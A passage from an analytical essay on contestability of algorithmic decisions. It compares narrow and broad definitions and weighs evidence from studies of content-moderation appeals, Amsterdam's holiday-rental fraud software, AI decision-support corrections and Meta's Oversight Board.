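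They separate this from two other things that people want from explanations: recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time, and justification, which is the case for using a model at all. They think Alfrink and colleagues' definition includes much that belongs under justification, and that contesting a decision requires different information from justifying a model. An applicant contesting a rejection needs to know what happened in her own case, while developers justifying a model need evidence about its performance across a whole population.

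In one of their examples, a model rejects a job applicant called Kenji. It would have accepted him with another year of experience, and it would also have accepted him if he had been white. The first fact gives him recourse, while the second gives him grounds to contest the decision. A company that can choose which explanation to offer has an incentive to tell him only about the year of experience. If researchers treated all explanations as support for contestability, they might count that explanation as a success.

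The narrow definition also has a practical difficulty. A model might reject an applicant even if she were white, and even if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, somebody has to test combinations of characteristics as well as single ones. If there are *n* characteristics with one alternative each, there are 2^*n* − 1 changes to test, which is 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants try a limited number of changes themselves. This would give decision subjects the kind of interaction with a model that Lyons and colleagues had associated with expert users in 2019, so even a narrow definition doesn't entirely separate what decision subjects do from what expert users do.

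Another argument for separating the terms is about the burden of proof. Huang and Grote say that in contestation the decision subject has to find the error, whereas developers have to show that a model is reliable. If an organisation treated reliability as just another thing people can contest, it could release a poor model and wait for complaints. Hirsbrunner and Kleemann cite the opposite view of contestation, that the operator should have to show that a disputed decision was fair. That would be better for decision subjects, but they would still have to know enough to complain.

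The narrow definition concerns only information, however, so a company could satisfy it by giving an excellent explanation and then ignore the complaint. Huang and Grote treat the legal protection against this as a background condition. For simplicity, they also assume that a decision is fully automated. This excludes the case that the idea came from, in which a counsellor's supervisor has the final say.

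### The case for keeping the practices together

Pi and colleagues provide the best evidence for a broad meaning of contestability. They analysed 43 real cases in which people made demands of those responsible for AI. People contested single outputs, the design of a system, the purpose of its use, the conduct of the institution behind it, and the infrastructure. Disputes typically began with a concrete harm and expanded to its causes.

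In one case, people in Idaho challenged cuts to their care under Medicaid, a public health programme. The state said the formula it used to set their budgets was a trade secret. They argued that the state had denied them a meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts because they couldn't examine the formula. In 2017 they won a court order for the state to replace the formula, but the state had not fully done so when Pi and colleagues wrote, about fourteen years into the dispute. A researcher who studied only appeals against individual budgets would have missed most of this dispute.

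The cases can't show how often disputes widen, though. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-impact cases from academic work, the news and a database of AI incidents, which they searched for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit". A claimant who sent in her payslips and got her money back within a week would probably not appear in these sources. Yulu Pi had also helped to organise the 2024 workshop, so at least one of the researchers already favoured a broader view.

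There is also reason to expect some disputes to widen, however the researchers chose their cases. If the woman in the Robodebt example says that the agency copied her income incorrectly, her objection applies only to her, but if she says that averaging misrepresents people with uneven incomes, it applies to all of them. An agency that accepts the second objection has no good reason to cancel her debt and keep theirs. Appealing an outcome is therefore hard to separate from disputing the system when the complaint is about a rule.

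The practices also meet some of the same obstacles, including secrecy. The Houston teachers came up against trade secrets. In one of Pi and colleagues' cases, a dispute over a data centre, the company had required confidentiality agreements that prevented elected representatives from telling residents about its plans. People who have learned to get past secrecy in one kind of dispute may have useful advice for those in another.

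Still, the three practices are not interchangeable. A vendor that lets supervisors edit its product's scores could truthfully call the product contestable, in the sense of correcting a tool in use, even if the counsellors being scored cannot appeal. A successful trial with those supervisors would also provide little evidence about whether appeals work. Using the term broadly is defensible when naming a research field, but anyone making a claim about a particular product or experiment should specify who can challenge what and who must respond.

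The word is not yet widely used outside that field. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) draws on interviews with experts about the regulation of public-sector AI. They knew appeals and redress well, but "contestability" and the design research behind it were new to some of them. One preferred the word "redress". That describes more clearly what the woman with the false debt wants, but it hardly covers an official who corrects her record before she receives a notice.

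## Does building in a means of challenge do what its advocates claimed?

So far there is little evidence that it does, mainly because researchers have more often measured how people feel about a means of challenge than what it changes. Between 2017 and 2019, advocates of contestability made four claims that researchers could test:

| Claim | Who made it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions become more legitimate to the people they affect | The organisers of the 2019 CSCW workshop | Whether decision subjects see the decisions as fairer, and have good reason to |
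| Challenges catch errors | Hirsch and colleagues | How many wrong decisions people get corrected, and how many right ones reviewers wrongly reverse |
| Professionals stay engaged | Kluttz and colleagues | Whether professionals question bad advice more often if they can answer back |
| Feedback improves the models | Hirsch and colleagues, Kluttz and colleagues | The error rate on new cases before and after the corrections |

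As late as 2025, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues observed in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* that most work on contestable AI was theoretical and rarely considered decision subjects' views.

### Do appeals make decisions seem fairer?

The most direct test of the claim about legitimacy is a large online experiment from 2020 on content moderation, the process by which social media platforms decide which posts and accounts to remove. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal at all. They measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found the decisions, and how much control people felt they had. To the researchers' surprise, none of the appeal designs did better than having no appeal.

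The appeals people wrote suggest one reason. Many people disputed the decision itself, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, to automation, and to the inconsistency of the whole system. An appeal that can only restore a post does little for someone who thinks software shouldn't judge posts at all. The paper's title, *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, suggests another reason, which is that people who expect the company to ignore them are unlikely to think better of it for offering an appeal form.

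The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show that appeals are useless. A user who gets an account back has gained something even if they still think the platform is unfair. But the result is evidence against the hope that offering an appeal will by itself make people accept automated decisions.

Other studies have had more encouraging results. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), researchers asked 2,936 people in the United States to report inappropriate posts using one of 54 randomly assigned versions of a reporting tool. People felt they had more of a voice if the tool included a text box for comments, and found the process more transparent if it showed the platform's guidelines. However, they were reporting somebody else's post, so they had less at stake than a person whose own account has been removed.

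In a 2021 paper on content moderation, Vaccaro and colleagues also cite a study of software that divides goods among people, in which contestable design consistently improved perceived fairness. They say it did so by showing people the inherent limits of any decision. Someone who tries to divide the goods herself may find that every division disappoints somebody, and may then accept her original share as fair even though nobody has corrected an error.

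Another, more troubling reason to be careful with opinions as a measure comes from Vaccaro's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems*, which reports that control settings made social media users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. If an appeal form had the same effect, a company could raise satisfaction by adding one without reading any appeals. Measuring only satisfaction wouldn't reveal this unless the study included a dummy form for comparison.

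### What do people say they want?

For their 2025 paper, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had let their homes to tourists. They based the interviews on software that the city of Amsterdam had proposed in 2019 to help find illegal holiday rentals. When somebody reported an address, the software would estimate the probability that it was being rented illegally, and civil servants would decide whether to investigate. The city had not started using the system by January 2024, so the researchers asked the interviewees to imagine that it had flagged them.

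Each participant read a letter with her name and address on it. The letter said she had let her home illegally and could face a penalty of up to €21,750, and gave her six weeks to object by telephone. The interviewer then showed her an information sheet about the software. It listed the features that had raised her risk score, such as her street (+3.87), whether the report was anonymous (+2.5) and the number of rooms (+0.61).

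All the participants prioritized knowing why the software had flagged them, but they couldn't learn what they needed from the list of features. One of them said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." A high figure for her street may be why the software flagged her, but she can't tell from it which rule she is supposed to have broken.

How much people wanted to challenge the warning depended on what they imagined had happened. An owner who had broken the rules would accept it if the city showed her the evidence. An owner with a licence could send in a copy. An owner who had never let her home to tourists would be in the hardest position, because she would have to prove that something hadn't happened. This was the only situation in which some participants started to question the software itself as well as its result, and they thought this would be more feasible as a group. One said he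 would not immediately try to discredit the system if he knew nobody else who had received a letter.

Participants generally wanted a human reviewer, and many wanted one who understood AI. Many also asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, because they expected the city to know much more than they did. These requests go well beyond a dispute button and would cost far more to meet.

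The participants also agreed that correcting the software's mistakes wasn't their responsibility. A few wanted compensation for the time they would lose if the city wrongly accused them, and one thought city employees should challenge the software's result before sending any letter. This complicates the case for contestability, because a person who has done nothing wrong may see a means of challenge as unpaid work that better checking would have spared her, even if designers see it as giving her power.

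Twenty-one interviews about an imaginary letter can't show how people would behave when facing a real penalty. The participants were also unusually well prepared, since five had a background in computer science and four in law. Those willing to question how the developers had built the system had experience of fairness in AI, and only two participants worked on AI from that perspective. The researchers acknowledge that they had already argued for contestable systems. Still, if people this well educated doubted that they could use technical information in an objection, most other people would probably find it harder.

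### Why do people prefer human reviewers?

Wanting human review does not show that it works better. Vaccaro found that users called for it, yet appeals did not improve their view of the platform. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that people want control over the process because it gives them a better chance of a favourable result, and that they prefer human reviewers because a human seems easier to influence than an algorithm. In the paper's online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human reviewers.

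If the theory is right, people want human review partly because they want someone to persuade. A human reviewer may help an owner with an unusual but honest explanation, but may equally help a dishonest owner who talks well. Participants in Yurrita and colleagues' study gave less self-interested reasons, such as a human's ability to handle situations the rules don't clearly cover. People may have both motives, and may be unaware of the wish to persuade or unwilling to admit it.

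### Do challenges catch errors?

None of these studies measured how many errors people got corrected. The experiments measured perceptions, and the interviews concerned a system that nobody had used. Figures from working appeals systems are much larger, but they don't provide that measure either.

Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* describes the effects of a new feature that lets people explain their posts when they appeal. It reports more than 7.3 million appeals on Facebook and Instagram between 1 and 28 February 2024. But the number of appeals and the use of the feature show only that people wanted to object. Determining whether the feature helped to correct errors would require data on how often Meta reversed its decisions when users gave an explanation and when they didn't, and how many of those reversals were right.

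Reversals by a higher body are hard to interpret too. In 2022, users made 1,290,942 appeals over removed content to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, according to the technology news site Gizmodo. The Board overturned Meta's original decision in nine of 12 high-profile cases (75%). Cases that attract this much attention are likely to be unusual or difficult, so that rate doesn't show how often Meta's decisions are wrong overall. The Board decided only one such case for about every 108,000 appeals, so its main value can't lie in correcting individual mistakes.

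Counting corrected errors also requires a definition of an error. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. A decision is normatively contestable if it gets the facts about the person wrong, as when a university punishes a student for cheating she didn't do. It is epistemically contestable if it misjudges what the available information warrants, as when a lender classes an applicant as high-risk even though its own data indicate a low risk of default.

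Suppose a university's software searches for exam papers with the same unusual mistakes and flags two friends who didn't cheat but had revised from the same faulty notes. The software worked correctly, since shared mistakes are a reasonable ground for suspicion. A reviewer who runs the same check on the same papers will find no fault with the result, and the friends can clear themselves only by producing the notes. But if the software had confused one student's paper with another's, a careful reviewer could have found the error without hearing from either student.

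Here a means of challenge has an advantage over ordinary review, because the students have the missing evidence. A study that combined the two kinds of error could miss this advantage. A study would also have to count the guilty students who escaped punishment by telling a convincing story about shared notes, so the researchers would need to know who had cheated. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory but very hard in a university, which may be part of the reason researchers so often ask about perceptions instead.

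### Do professionals stay engaged?

Direct tests of this claim are hard to find. Vaccaro and colleagues wrote in 2021 that practice had borne out the case for contestable expert systems. They cited work suggesting that systems can become more understandable, useful and accountable when practitioners can contest decisions. They also cited work on lawyers' software. According to their summary, this software needs transparent and configurable processes to ensure proper decisions, which is a recommendation rather than a measured effect.

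A more specific proposal, from philosophy, is to build in "defeaters", pieces of information that give a user reason to doubt an output. An undercutting defeater suggests that the system is unreliable in this case. For example, a program that detects pneumonia could warn a doctor that it was trained on very few scans of children. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is wrong, such as a laboratory test that points to another illness. The proposal has since appeared in research on the operators of autonomous systems.

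Defeaters might work better than a general invitation to disagree, because they give a busy professional a reason to look again at one case and not at the others. But designers can provide them only for failures they have thought of, and a doctor who gets used to seeing warnings might take the absence of one as a sign that the output is right. The philosophical case for defeaters rests on an analysis of how systems go wrong, including a risk-classification algorithm used by the Dutch tax agency. It doesn't show how often professionals would notice a defeater or act on it. To find out, researchers could give doctors the same mixture of good and bad advice with and without defeaters, and count how much of each kind they rejected.

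### Does feedback improve the models?

A built-in means of challenge can do what its advocates claimed, at least under favourable conditions. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* tested whether correcting one recommendation could improve others. The program it tested gives each argument for or against a medical treatment a base score for its initial strength. In the case chosen for correction, the program had ranked radiotherapy and surgery above temozolomide, a chemotherapy drug.

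The researchers made small changes to the base scores for radiotherapy and clarified the descriptions of two pieces of information about surgery. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* reports that these changes gave a perfect result for this patient and substantially improved the program's overall performance. Kluttz and colleagues had hoped for this when they wrote that professionals should be able to train systems.

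But the researchers made the challenge themselves, and they had labels with the right answers. They also deliberately chose a version of the program that performed only moderately well, which left more room for improvement. A doctor in a clinic would know less about how the program works, might be wrong about the treatment, and would have to find time to edit the program's arguments. The experiment shows that one well-informed correction can bring benefits beyond the case being corrected, but not whether a hundred corrections from doctors who disagree with each other would do the same.

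Organisations can learn from challenges without changing a model. Facebook removed a cartoon, posted by a user in a comment, that mocked the contradiction between denying the Armenian genocide and claiming that the victims deserved it. The Oversight Board overturned the removal because a majority thought the post fell under an exception for content that condemns hatred or raises awareness of it. In 2021 the Board also recommended that users be able to claim such an exception when they appeal. Meta introduced the option to explain a post on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram that November.

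One person's dispute changed the appeals process for everybody, though it took about two years. Appeals by the Native American users whom Facebook had suspended over their names had brought no such change. The change in the cartoon case was to the appeals form, so it doesn't show that Facebook's software got better at telling mockery from hatred.

### The costs of a means of challenge

Reviewing challenges takes a lot of time. If human reviewers spent two minutes on each of the 7.3 million appeals that Meta counted in February 2024, they would need about 243,000 hours, which is a month's work for more than 1,500 full-time reviewers. Software could do most of the reviewing, but many people would then be appealing one machine's decision to another machine, which participants in Yurrita and colleagues' study generally did not want.

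Delay also harms the person who appeals. Vaccaro and colleagues describe how Francie Latour wrote on Facebook about a man who had shouted racist abuse at her two young sons in a shop. She quoted his words, and Facebook deleted the post within 20 minutes, when only two friends had had a chance to respond. Latour wanted support that day. If Facebook had restored the post a week later, it would have recorded a corrected error, but she would still have missed most of that support.

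The burden is also likely to fall most heavily on people who already have more trouble with moderation. Researchers at Instagram found that its software was 50% more likely to disable the accounts of Black, Indigenous and other users of colour. If each appeal takes an hour, these users as a group lose more hours than others, even if every appeal succeeds. Artists also described learning to censor their own work to protect their accounts, and pictures they never post don't appear in the statistics on appeals.

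Some of those who do appeal find the process itself unfair. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) studied users whose content or accounts the platforms had removed, including activists, sex workers and sex educators. It found loopholes in the platforms' automated appeals that left room for discrimination. The study describes how these users saw the process, and people who have lost their accounts are unlikely to view it favourably. But they may also have lost their income, so a bad appeals process harms them more than it harms most people.

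Gaming is harder to measure. According to the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board’s Impact on Meta*, people whose content had been removed under the hate speech rules made more than seven million appeals in February 2024. Eight in ten used the new option to give context, and of those, one in three said that the post was a joke and one in five that it was meant to raise awareness. People therefore said they were joking in nearly two million appeals that month. Some of them must have been, but anybody can choose that answer, and it is most useful to people who have no better defence. Reviewers will restore real hate speech if they believe the answer too readily, but if they learn to ignore it, they will return to the mistakes that the option was supposed to prevent.

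Remedies can create new opportunities for gaming the system. One participant in Yurrita and colleagues' study suggested that if the city found it had wrongly flagged someone, it should stop the software from flagging that person again. This would spare innocent owners from having to clear their names every year, but an owner who had been cleared once could then start renting illegally with much less risk of being caught.

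Finally, a means of challenge may change nothing, which can be worse than having none. The organisation can point to the form as proof that it listens, and the people who use it lose time they might have spent complaining to a journalist or a regulator.

### How advocates reply

Advocates can reply that most of this evidence concerns appeals, and that contestability was always meant to be broader. In 2021 Vaccaro and colleagues themselves distinguished appeals from contestability, which lets people help shape how a system decides. On this view, the poor results for appeals in the 2020 experiment were a reason to try the newer remedy.

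To explore what that might involve, the researchers held nine online workshops in June 2020 with 33 people from three groups that had suffered from moderation: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. The participants' designs centred on better representation of groups like theirs, better communication and more compassion from the platforms. The distinction is fair, and the 2020 result should not be treated as a verdict on contestability as a whole. But the workshops produced ideas for systems and did not test any, so the broader claim still has no positive result to support it.

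Another reply is that early challenges could save as much work as they create. Lyons, Velloso and Miller suggest that people who can check and correct the information a system has used about them may understand the system better and have less need to appeal later. This is most plausible for simple factual errors. An owner who sees that the city has no record of her licence can send it in before anybody writes her a warning letter. The check would help less with a person who disagrees with the rule, and showing people their data could also prompt objections they would not otherwise have made. An organisation could find out fairly easily whether the check reduces the total number of challenges by offering it to a random half of its applicants.

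Some failures may also have little to do with the design. Without the legal protection that Huang and Grote treat as a background condition, even an excellent form won't help an owner much, because the city has no duty to read what she writes. They add that when a human makes the final decision, the owner needs to understand both how the software reached its recommendation and how that person used it. This reply is reasonable, but it lowers the value of the original proposal, since designers can't create the legal protection that their forms depend on.

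The reply that depends least on experiments is that people are owed a chance to answer an accusation, whether or not it makes them feel better. Yurrita and colleagues describe contestability as a way to protect people's dignity and autonomy. An innocent student accused of cheating is owed a hearing even if hearings correct few errors and leave most students as dissatisfied as before. If that is right, low satisfaction is a weak objection to contestability. But the student is owed a hearing that could change the result, so an organisation would still have to show that people with good evidence sometimes win.
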